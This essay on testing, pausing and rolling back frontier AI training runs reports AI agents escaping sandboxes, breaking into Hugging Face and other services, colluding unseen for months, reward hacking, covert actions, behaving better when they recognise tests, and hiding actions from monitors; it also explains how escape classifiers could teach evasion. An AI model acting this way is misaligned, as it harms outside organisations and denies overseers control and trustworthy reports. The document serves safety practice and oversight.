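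Weak prompting can also hide a dangerous capability. A test measures what a model achieves with the instructions, tools and time that the testers provide. An attacker may provide better instructions and tools, allow more time, or try more often. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a test with one attempt will usually miss this, but an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Before accepting a pass, testers should try better prompts and tools, allow many attempts, and perhaps fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the score is still rising when they stop, they have not found the model's limit. A developer may need to act before finding that limit, as OpenAI did in August when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

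A test can also be too short to reveal a failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had missed. Long tasks give a model more chances to do something unwanted. If the chance is 0.1% at each step, for example, a 20-step test will show a problem about 2% of the time, but a 1,000-step task will show one about 63% of the time. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant. Tests built from past failures are less likely to reveal new kinds of failure.

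Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports joint work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI and Apollo measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions fell after training against them, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models had become more aware of being tested, which might have affected the results.

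A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $p$ when it does not recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a fraction $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$p(1-a).$$

With $p$ at 13%, a model that recognised 97% of the tests would score 0.4% without any improvement in its underlying behaviour. This is an extreme case, and OpenAI's results don't show that it happened with o3. But a falling rate alone doesn't rule it out, so a developer should also measure how often the model recognises a test and compare its behaviour when it does and when it doesn't.

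Developers often look for signs of recognition in a model's chain of thought, but this reasoning can be misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, showing that it does not always reflect a model's real motivations or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Even so, NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit rewards without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI now evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If monitors become less reliable, a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

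Sometimes the explanation is simply that the monitors were not running. The July attack on Hugging Face began during evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language news report. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its improved monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, and nobody has published an independent check. The replay is a strong reason to monitor every run, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack.

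### Identifying the kind of failure

To confirm a failure, the developer should start by reading the transcripts, because the test itself may be at fault. For example, a broken grader can mark a correct refusal as a violation. Once the developer has confirmed the failure, it needs to find out whether the cause is the model's ability, its behaviour or the protections around it.

If the test is sound, the developer can change one condition at a time to find the cause. It can check for a capability failure by openly asking the model to do the dangerous task in a sealed environment. If the model can do it, the developer needs safeguards for that ability, even if the model never tries the task unprompted. The developer can check for a behaviour failure by repeating the original task with working safeguards and clear limits on what the model may do. If the model still tries to exceed those limits,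 its behaviour is at fault. Engineers can check for a safeguard failure by testing the sandbox and monitoring directly, without relying on the model to find the weakness again.

OpenAI divides some of this work between two automated investigators, according to NDTV Profit. One looks for security incidents that need immediate intervention, such as a sandbox escape. The other looks for misaligned behaviour that may deserve further study even when it poses no immediate risk. An escape like the one in September should go to both investigators.

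### Finding when the behaviour began

A developer that has saved checkpoints throughout training can search them for the first one that shows the behaviour. Suppose it has 64 checkpoints in order, and the last one has failed. It tests checkpoint 32 first. If that checkpoint shows the behaviour, the problem began at or before checkpoint 32; otherwise, it began later. The developer then tests the middle of the remaining range and repeats this until one candidate is left. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough ($2^6 = 64$). At 800 trials per test, the search takes 4,800 trials, compared with 51,200 for testing every checkpoint.

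This method works only if the behaviour appears once and then persists, and if the tests give the right answers. If each of the six tests has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will be. A mistake in the first test sends the search into the wrong half of the archive. The developer should therefore finish by running larger tests on the last apparently clean copy and the first bad one.

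A behaviour may also come and go during training. Halving the range will then find a point where the behaviour appeared, but perhaps not the first. The developer can reduce this risk by testing every eighth copy before narrowing the search. With 64 copies, this takes seven tests, because the last copy has already failed, and three more to search the gap between two tested copies. The extra tests can show whether the behaviour appeared more than once, although they could miss a short episode that falls within a gap.

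Some behaviours have no clear starting point. If the rate rises slowly from 0.2% to 2.5%, the search will find roughly where it crossed the limit, which may be long after the cause. Low ability can also hide the start. An early checkpoint may be inclined to cheat but lack the skill, and a model still in pretraining may not follow instructions well enough to take the test. Evaluation awareness can make a later checkpoint look clean. It helps to plot the rate of bad behaviour beside the model's general ability and its rate of test recognition, since a change in either may explain an apparent start or end.

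### Finding the cause

The search narrows the problem to a short stretch of training. If the last checkpoint to pass is from step 41,000 and the first to fail is from step 42,000, the developer can look at what changed in those 1,000 steps, such as a new dataset, a modified grader or a new set of RL tasks. But a change made in that period is only a possible cause, particularly if several things changed together.

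An ablation tests a suspected cause by removing it. If the suspected cause is a new dataset, for example, the developer returns to the last clean checkpoint and repeats the stretch of training without that dataset, keeping everything else the same. It should also repeat the stretch with nothing removed. If the behaviour comes back in the unchanged run but not in the run without the dataset, the dataset probably contributed to it.

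One run of each kind may not be enough, because chance also affects training. Ziegler and colleagues found considerable variation between their runs and cautioned that one apparent advantage of their method might be largely noise. They also had trouble isolating causes when they collected human ratings, trained the reward model and fine-tuned the language model at the same time. They could often find a bug only by temporarily separating these parts, and they recommended working in batches, with the reward model fixed during each round of fine-tuning. Without this separation, a developer may be unable to tell whether a behaviour came from the ratings, the reward model or the RL training.

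The same paper describes how researchers traced an unwanted behaviour. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, but the models mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. When RL started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, copying fell to 6% and 30%, so the starting model made a difference. One explanation was that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. This didn't explain why the raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. The researchers concluded that the raters were not measuring quality as intended, perhaps because they could work faster by checking for copied sentences. More training with the same ratings would not have fixed this problem.

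When a stretch of training contains too many examples to remove one by one, data attribution can help to choose which to test. It estimates how much each example contributed to a particular behaviour. One simple method uses the gradients that training already relies on. Let $L(z)$ be the model's error on a training example $z$, and $L(b)$ its error on a bad answer $b$, so that a lower $L(b)$ means the model is more likely to give that answer. A small training step on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $L(b)$ by approximately

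$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(b).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on $z$ makes the bad answer more likely. The developer can add up these estimates over several saved checkpoints and rank the examples by their totals.

The ranking is approximate. Optimizers such as Adam do not follow the gradient exactly, and a behaviour may come from thousands of examples that each have a tiny effect. In RL, the highest-ranked examples will often be the model's own attempts, so the developer also has to check why the grader rewarded them. The developer can then test the ranking with an ablation. If removing the highest-ranked examples lowers the rate of bad behaviour more than removing the same number at random, those examples probably helped to cause it.

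## Pausing a run, and the frontier runs known to have been paused

A pause gives a developer time to repair a confirmed failure without training the model further. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their frontier training for safety reasons in 2026, and OpenAI reportedly abandoned one run. In most of these cases, the company stopped after a model had done something unauthorised on real systems, and scheduled checkpoint tests played a smaller part.

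### What a developer can pause

Developers use the word "pause" for measures of very different sizes. The smallest is to withdraw only the training environments that look risky and continue the run on the rest. An RL run draws its tasks from many environments, each of which combines a set of tasks with the tools the model can use and a grader that scores the result. Withdrawing some of them also changes what the model learns, because it gets no practice at the withdrawn tasks and, if the run stays the same size, more practice at the others. For example, if the withdrawn environments supplied 20% of the tasks, each remaining environment would supply a quarter more than before ($1/0.8 = 1.25$).

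Stopping one run makes sense when the fault is specific to that run, such as a new grader that rewards cheating. If the fault is in software that many runs share, such as the sandbox, the developer has to stop every run that uses it.

A wider pause stops a model from using tools anywhere. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Halting only training would have left much of the danger in place, because a model can attack a server during an evaluation without any change to its weights.

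A developer can also postpone a run that has not started. This is the easiest kind of pause, because there is no half-finished work to save and restore. Companies and journalists often describe a postponed run as paused, but it has no checkpoint that could have failed a gate.

### Saving and restarting a run

In a planned stop, the operator lets the current training step finish, saves a checkpoint and shuts the job down, so the run loses almost nothing. In an emergency stop, the job ends at once and loses all progress since the last save. If the software saves every hour, an emergency stop loses half an hour of work on average, which is a minor loss if the model may be acting outside its sandbox.

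RL runs are harder to stop cleanly than pretraining runs. At any moment, the model may be partway through thousands of tasks, and a copy of its weights does not include that unfinished work. The developer can let the tasks finish before saving, but this keeps a possibly dangerous model using tools for longer. If the developer discards them instead, most of the discarded tasks will be long ones. If a run starts equal numbers of six-minute and six-hour tasks, about 60 long tasks are in progress for every short one, because they take 60 times as long. A single stop has little effect, but frequent stops would leave the model with too little training on long tasks unless the software put the discarded ones back in the queue.

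To restart, the developer loads the saved checkpoint. *SOLAR* describes a small run that returned almost exactly to its course this way because everything else was kept the same. After a safety pause, the developer has usually changed something on purpose. For example, the new sandbox may block the internet, or a new monitor may interrupt some attempts. Such changes can lower the model's scores by making the tasks harder, which can look like a fault in the restored checkpoint. To find out which is the cause, the developer can first repeat a few recorded training steps under the old settings, without live tools, and check that the results match. It should switch to the new environments only after they do.

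Restarting everything at once would also make it hard to tell which repair had failed if something went wrong again. OpenAI restarted in stages in summer 2026. It restored a more limited way for models to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and used smaller training runs to test its safeguards before going ahead with the largest one.

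### Whether the hardware sits idle

A paused run frees its chips for other work. In an interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems. Fortune reported that work on customer products and some other research also continued during the August slowdown.

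Some of this capacity does not go back to training when the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers. A cluster that could run 120 agents without monitoring can therefore run about 100 with it.

A broad halt limits what else a company can do with its chips. If the company stops its most capable models from taking evaluations and using tools, it also stops some of the research that could show whether its repairs work, so the halt needs exceptions for safety testing. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments before it ended its September halt, although it is unclear which models it used.

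The length of a pause may depend more on the availability of engineers than on that of chips. For example, the workloads that OpenAI paused in August had to wait for engineers to move them. Anthropic faced a similar shortage of staff in the spring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

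### What a pause leaves in place

The last checkpoint of a paused run can do everything it could do when training stopped, and a thief who takes its weights and optimizer state can continue the training. A pause after a capability failure therefore gives little protection if the developer doesn't secure the checkpoint well. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI listed tighter control over access to model weights among its responses. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

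A developer can keep using a model internally after pausing its training. Staff can still give tools to the latest checkpoint, so the developer has to restrict internal use separately, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its long-horizon model. A pause in training also doesn't prevent a release. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training in the summer and released the model in early September.

A pause also cannot undo what a model has already done elsewhere. The Tribune reported that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those notifications went out long after training had resumed.

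### The publicly known cases

At least seven decisions from 2026 are relevant to whether a developer has stopped a frontier run for safety reasons. They differ in what was stopped and whether training had begun.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | RL run for Mythos Preview, which then resumed from an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training discarded | Signs of reward hacking during the run |
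| OpenAI, July to August | RL training on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, with concern about Astra |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest RL run | Until August 28 | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Unauthorised actions during cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training gained internet access |
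| OpenAI, September | The run in which this happened | For good | The same |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | A higher internal standard, with no incident |

The February case comes closest to a training checkpoint failing a safety gate. Anthropic saw the model exploiting its rewards, went back to a checkpoint from before it had learned to do so, and changed the training environments. Anthropic did not announce a halt, so this was mainly a rollback.

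### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and, according to Fortune, also broke into four other services. OpenAI staff later told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been working together for months without the company's knowledge. A problem that old could affect much more than one run. OpenAI halted the riskiest tool use across its research clusters at once. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.

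OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to RL environments as one source of such behaviour. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in, found agents pursuing high scores rather than a longer-term scheme. If the environments had taught the agents to chase scores, more RL in them could make the behaviour worse, which is a good reason to stop RL in particular.

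OpenAI has given different accounts of why it paused. In August, it named both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities, but it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune reported. On September 1, OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the incident and served to harden its training systems. Altman told Heath that another reason was "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models.

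Going by the dates, the incident seems to have come first, and Astra added to the concern. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6. Earlier that week, according to Axios, a member of its technical staff had told the Black Hat conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Astra's evaluations then led OpenAI to partially pause work on that model. Of the OpenAI cases, this is the closest to a checkpoint failing a test.

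It is less clear whether OpenAI stopped its largest RL run partway through and kept the checkpoint, or postponed the run before it began. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold. Two weeks later, it wrote that on August 28 it had "restarted" a large run that was "previously paused". "Restarted" suggests that the run had already begun, but OpenAI also wrote that it had "held back" larger runs for future versions of Astra, which fits a postponement better. The safest description is that OpenAI delayed the run by an unknown number of weeks.

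OpenAI said it went ahead because new safety and security requirements were in place. After the August 28 restart, it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It didn't give exact start and end dates for the two-week pause.

### OpenAI's September halt and the run it gave up

OpenAI's next pause was shorter but covered more. After a model in training reached the internet on September 20 and the automatic stop failed, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

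OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after pausing them. Some news reports give the wrong date for the breach that triggered the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, puts it on September 2, but an 11-day pause that ended on October 1 must have begun on September 20. The date in the syndicated version may be missing a zero.

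The halt may not have affected pretraining. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned only RL training and internal use. Pretraining on stored text doesn't require a model to use tools, so OpenAI had less reason to stop it after the September breach. Headlines about a pause in training the most advanced models can therefore make the halt sound more complete than OpenAI described.

An incident forced this halt, and OpenAI did not report a failed checkpoint test before it. The company based the restart on security tests, repairs and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems. It had agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. This was a more demanding check than confirming that the original fault was gone, because the agents also looked for other ways out.

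Outside evidence on OpenAI's repairs is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Their review also predates the restart, so it cannot confirm that the environments were secure on October 1.

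TechSpot also reports that the model involved in the breach will not resume training. OpenAI plans to start a new run with additional alignment improvements. This is the clearest public case of a company permanently abandoning a run because of a safety problem, a more drastic step than a rollback within the same run.

The loss may have been modest by frontier standards. OpenAI called the system an internal research model, which suggests that it may not have been a candidate for release, and the size of the run is unknown. A new RL run can start from the same pretrained model, so OpenAI may have kept the most expensive part of the work. No public account shows that a developer has discarded an entire frontier model, including its pretraining, for safety reasons.

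### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's pause also followed incidents outside training. On July 30, the company reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities.

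Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused "higher-risk RL environments" for unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan describes this as pausing the training of unreleased models, but Anthropic's wording covers only some environments, so RL may have continued in others.

Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails held. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Real incidents exposed the problem first, and the company has since added tests for the behaviour it missed.

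During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that labels behaviour as acceptable or suspicious, to catch attempts to escape from training environments. It had already built a similar one for evaluations, which blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. In RL, if a blocked attempt scores zero, training pushes the model away from whatever the classifier detects, so the model may learn either to stop trying to escape or to try in ways that the classifier misses. One way to avoid teaching evasion is to leave blocked attempts out of the training update, so that they are neither rewarded nor penalised. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it, but did not describe the change.

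Anthropic restarted its RL environments one at a time. Most of its RL had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier.

Anthropic had also frozen part of its RL work in April, before any of these incidents came to light. It was producing environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. For about a month, it stopped all changes to its production environments and rebuilt the system behind them. Anthropic did not describe this as a halt to training, but freezing changes is a useful alternative to a full pause when a developer no longer knows what its runs contain.

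### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and that no incident had prompted the decision. Although the post's title calls this a pause, Amodei described delaying a run, not stopping one already under way.

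Anthropic set a standard, judged that it had not met it, and did not start the run. This is the clearest example of a gate before a run, although no checkpoint could have failed a test because the model did not exist yet. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment projects and to set up computing systems that better protect weights from theft. These protections are easier to install before a run than during one, because moving a run to a new system means stopping and restoring the job.

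Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, also cites a recent METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks of lost progress would equal about 12 weeks of progress a year earlier, though this overstates the delay's effect because Anthropic did not announce a halt to RL on its existing models.

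According to the same report, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Until then, it will not be clear whether the new standard can delay a run for longer than planned.

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training any future model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The rule, which Anthropic calls experimental, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. A fixed wait applies even if nobody has detected a failure, but 14 days may be too short to find a problem that appears only in long tasks.

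### Earlier cases and other developers

Fortune called OpenAI's August pause the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Axios suggested that the slowdown of Astra could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Both may be right, but neither outlet could have counted cases that companies had kept private. Anthropic, for example, did not disclose its February rollback until the end of August.

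The confirmed cases all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may also have paused runs, since a developer can stop a job, repair an environment and restart without telling anyone. A safety problem found early may never lead to a public incident, so the public record probably overrepresents halts that followed visible failures.

OpenAI and Anthropic have paused more often and disclosed more incidents than the other developers, but this does not show that they train more dangerously. Another developer with weaker monitoring could have the same problems and not know.

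### Telling a safety pause from a run that was going badly

OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to pause, when to restart and what to tell the public, so outsiders have to consider explanations other than safety. Training can stop because the hardware is unreliable, a software change has gone wrong, or the model is not improving. A company might prefer to call such a stop a safety pause, particularly while it is preparing to sell shares. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly planning trillion-dollar stock-market listings when they announced their summer pauses.

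There is strong outside evidence that the problems OpenAI and Anthropic gave as reasons for some of the pauses were real. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, and the UK AI Security Institute itself reported the Mythos 5 incident. A White House official also told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. This confirms the release plan, but not which training jobs stopped or for how long.

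Anthropic's November delay has less outside corroboration, because no public incident prompted it. Amodei announced it 11 days after the company went public. A listed company can face legal action if it misleads investors, which gives his statement some weight. But the announcement did not obviously hurt the company. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI, though one day of trading cannot show why.

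In RL, the difference between a safety problem and a poor run can also be small. A model that exploits its grader may become dangerous when it has powerful tools, but it is also bad at doing what customers want. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had started to add needless disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. A company with no interest in safety might have rolled back that run too. The safety reason may still be real, but the commercial motive makes the case weaker evidence of how the company would act if a dangerous model were also a very good product.

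Astra is a better test of this because its cyber ability made it both more valuable and more dangerous. OpenAI accepted delays to parts of Astra's development, but still finished and released the model within a month of first announcing that it might be at the Critical level. This suggests that OpenAI was willing to delay a model, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would abandon one.

Public pressure may also have affected the decisions. After the July incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. This is hard to check because the companies announced the pauses only after much of the paused work had resumed.

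Late disclosure makes a pause harder to verify. OpenAI revealed its two-week halt in August only after it was over, and announced the October 1 restart on October 23. Watching a data centre from outside would not help much, because the building may use about as much electricity as before if the developer gives the freed chips to other jobs.

A convincing check would need the developer's own records. Logs could show when a job stopped, how many steps it had completed and which checkpoint it resumed from. Test results from before the stop could show whether the model was failing a safety evaluation or just learning slowly. An outside reviewer could examine these records in confidence, to avoid helping competitors. Such access is possible, since METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

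Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she argued the aim should be "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. By that measure, the length of a pause matters less than whether the repairs were good enough, which outsiders still cannot see. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". None of the 2026 pauses was both predictable and verifiable, because the companies chose them case by case and no outside body has published a check of when any of the runs stopped and restarted.

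## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

A rollback returns the model to a checkpoint saved before the failure, whereas a pause leaves it unchanged. Engineers routinely roll back when hardware breaks or training becomes unstable. Rollbacks fix safety failures less reliably, because the fault may be older than the saved checkpoints and because the same training will probably produce it again.

### Restoring the run

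A rollback takes five steps:

1. Engineers stop the run and store the failed checkpoint separately, so that they can still study it.
2. They choose the copy to return to, usually one from before the behaviour first shows up in tests.
3. They load that copy onto the cluster, with its optimizer state, data position and other saved settings. In RL, they also need the matching version of any reward model that was learning alongside the main model.
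4. They repeat a few steps from the old log and check that the results match.
5. They change whatever caused the failure and resume training. They label the new checkpoints so that nobody confuses them with the discarded ones.

Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sometimes carry out the fourth step when nothing has failed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the engineers go back several training steps after changing the training code, then check that the loss, the model's error on its training data, matches the old curve bit for bit.

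How far back a developer can go depends on which checkpoints it has kept. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The software later deletes most of these but usually keeps one from every 5,000 steps. A developer that discovers a fault late may have only the widely spaced checkpoints left, and returning to the last one before the fault would discard an average of 2,500 steps of sound training. ByteDance can save after every step by holding copies in the memory and local disks of the training machines, which reduces training efficiency by less than 0.9%, but these recent copies are little help if the fault began much earlier.

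A developer that has only the weights from an earlier checkpoint can still restart training, but cannot repeat the original run exactly. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* began its second phase of pretraining from the weights alone. The team discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate from almost zero to its peak over 1,000 steps.

### Rollbacks for technical faults

Large runs stop often because the chips work through each step together, so one broken chip can halt the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, counts 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, or nearly nine a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. *OPT* (2022), on an earlier Meta model with 175 billion weights, reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months and estimates more than 70 automatic ones.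 Meta also released the engineers' logbook from that run.

The usual remedy for a broken machine is to swap it for a spare and relaunch from the latest checkpoint, as *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes for a model trained with 480 chips. ByteDance has automated much of this work, and one three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Wan and colleagues also use "rollback" to mean returning to older training code, which is a different repair from returning to older weights.

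After a hardware fault, the developer wants the same model back. A loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error, is closer to a safety failure because the problem is in the model itself. Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 loss spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, Google returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The OPT engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting.

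Some spikes don't need a rollback. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to random guessing. The Ling software skips the affected update and randomly mixes its data into later batches.

Rollbacks are still common in recent runs. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was rolled back 40 times in 450,000 steps of pretraining, not counting restarts from the latest checkpoint. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, and 35 of the 40 followed a loss spike.

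### Why the failure tends to return

One episode from the same run shows that a fault can survive a rollback. The loss rose about twentyfold around step 199,555, so training restarted from the checkpoint saved at step 199,500. The loss spiked again at almost the same point. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there. The run got past this point only after engineers went back to step 196,000. More spikes followed later, and the software restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times before engineers chose an earlier checkpoint.

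The checkpoint at step 199,500 apparently looked healthy when it was already close to failure. A safety team should expect the same of a checkpoint that only just passes its test. Rolling back somewhat further than the last checkpoint that passed is safer, especially if the rate of bad behaviour was already rising.

In RL, a rerun doesn't repeat the old run exactly, because the model makes new attempts at each task. But this randomness offers little protection if the grader still rewards cheating. Suppose that a model stumbles on a way to cheat in one of every 10,000 attempts. The chance that it finds the trick at least once in 100,000 attempts is

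$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

Once an attempt to cheat has succeeded, training makes similar attempts more likely. If the developer rolls back and changes nothing else, the model will probably still learn to cheat, though perhaps at a different point in training. PaLM's engineers could skip the offending data, but a faulty grader may affect thousands of tasks. The developer therefore has to repair the grader or withdraw the affected tasks before rerunning the training.

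### Faults that the loss does not show

Engineers can usually find a loss spike within the hour. The monitor in *K2-Horizon* checks the loss every 30 minutes. If the loss stays too high for ten steps in a row and the jump is large enough, the software returns to a checkpoint from before the jump. But a model that learns to deceive its users may have a smooth loss curve. In RL, its scores may even improve, because cheating earns reward.

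Ordinary abilities can also change without a visible effect on the loss. During one stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* dropped by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and about 15 on school mathematics. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. A developer therefore needs separate safety tests throughout training, and should test neighbouring checkpoints before rolling back, since a bad result may be temporary.

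The longer a fault goes undetected, the more training the developer has to discard. If a bad disposition forms at step 50,000 and a test first detects it at step 90,000, restarting from a checkpoint without it discards at least 40,000 steps of otherwise useful training.

### When a rollback helps

A rollback is most useful for a recent behaviour failure with a known cause. The restored model has never learned the behaviour, so the developer doesn't have to train it away and then wonder whether the model has learned to hide it. The developer still has to fix the cause. If the behaviour comes from pretraining data, returning to the start of RL will not remove it, and going back further may mean repeating most of the work.

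A capability failure is harder to undo, because dangerous abilities usually grow together with useful ones. Between the first and last stages of mid-training, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* improved from 85.8% to 93.8% on a coding test, from 70.7% to 84.9% on advanced science questions, and from 81.3% to 92.5% on competition mathematics. Returning to the earlier checkpoint to undo the coding gain would also have undone the gains in science and mathematics. If the developer then trained the model back up to the same general ability, the model would probably cross the danger threshold again.

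The main exception is an ability that comes from a narrow set of data. If a model became dangerous in biology soon after training on a collection of specialised papers, the developer could return to a checkpoint from before that point and resume training without them. This might remove much of the dangerous knowledge with little effect on the rest of the model. The developer would still need to secure or delete the failed checkpoint.

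Rolling back usually doesn't fix a safeguard failure, such as a leaking sandbox, because the safeguard still has the same flaw. It may help if the model has also learned to exploit that flaw. The developer should also roll back if an intruder or an agent could have altered the training data or the checkpoints during a breach, because it then can't trust any checkpoint saved after the breach, even one that passes its tests.

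### Where the failed checkpoint's work has gone

By the time a checkpoint fails, the developer may have used it to help train other models. Discarding its weights doesn't remove its influence on them. The developer has to trace several uses:

- Its answers may be in the training data of other models.
- It may have graded other models' attempts or chosen which examples to keep.
- It may have written RL tasks, or code that grades them.
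- Another model may contain some of its weights, because developers sometimes average several checkpoints.

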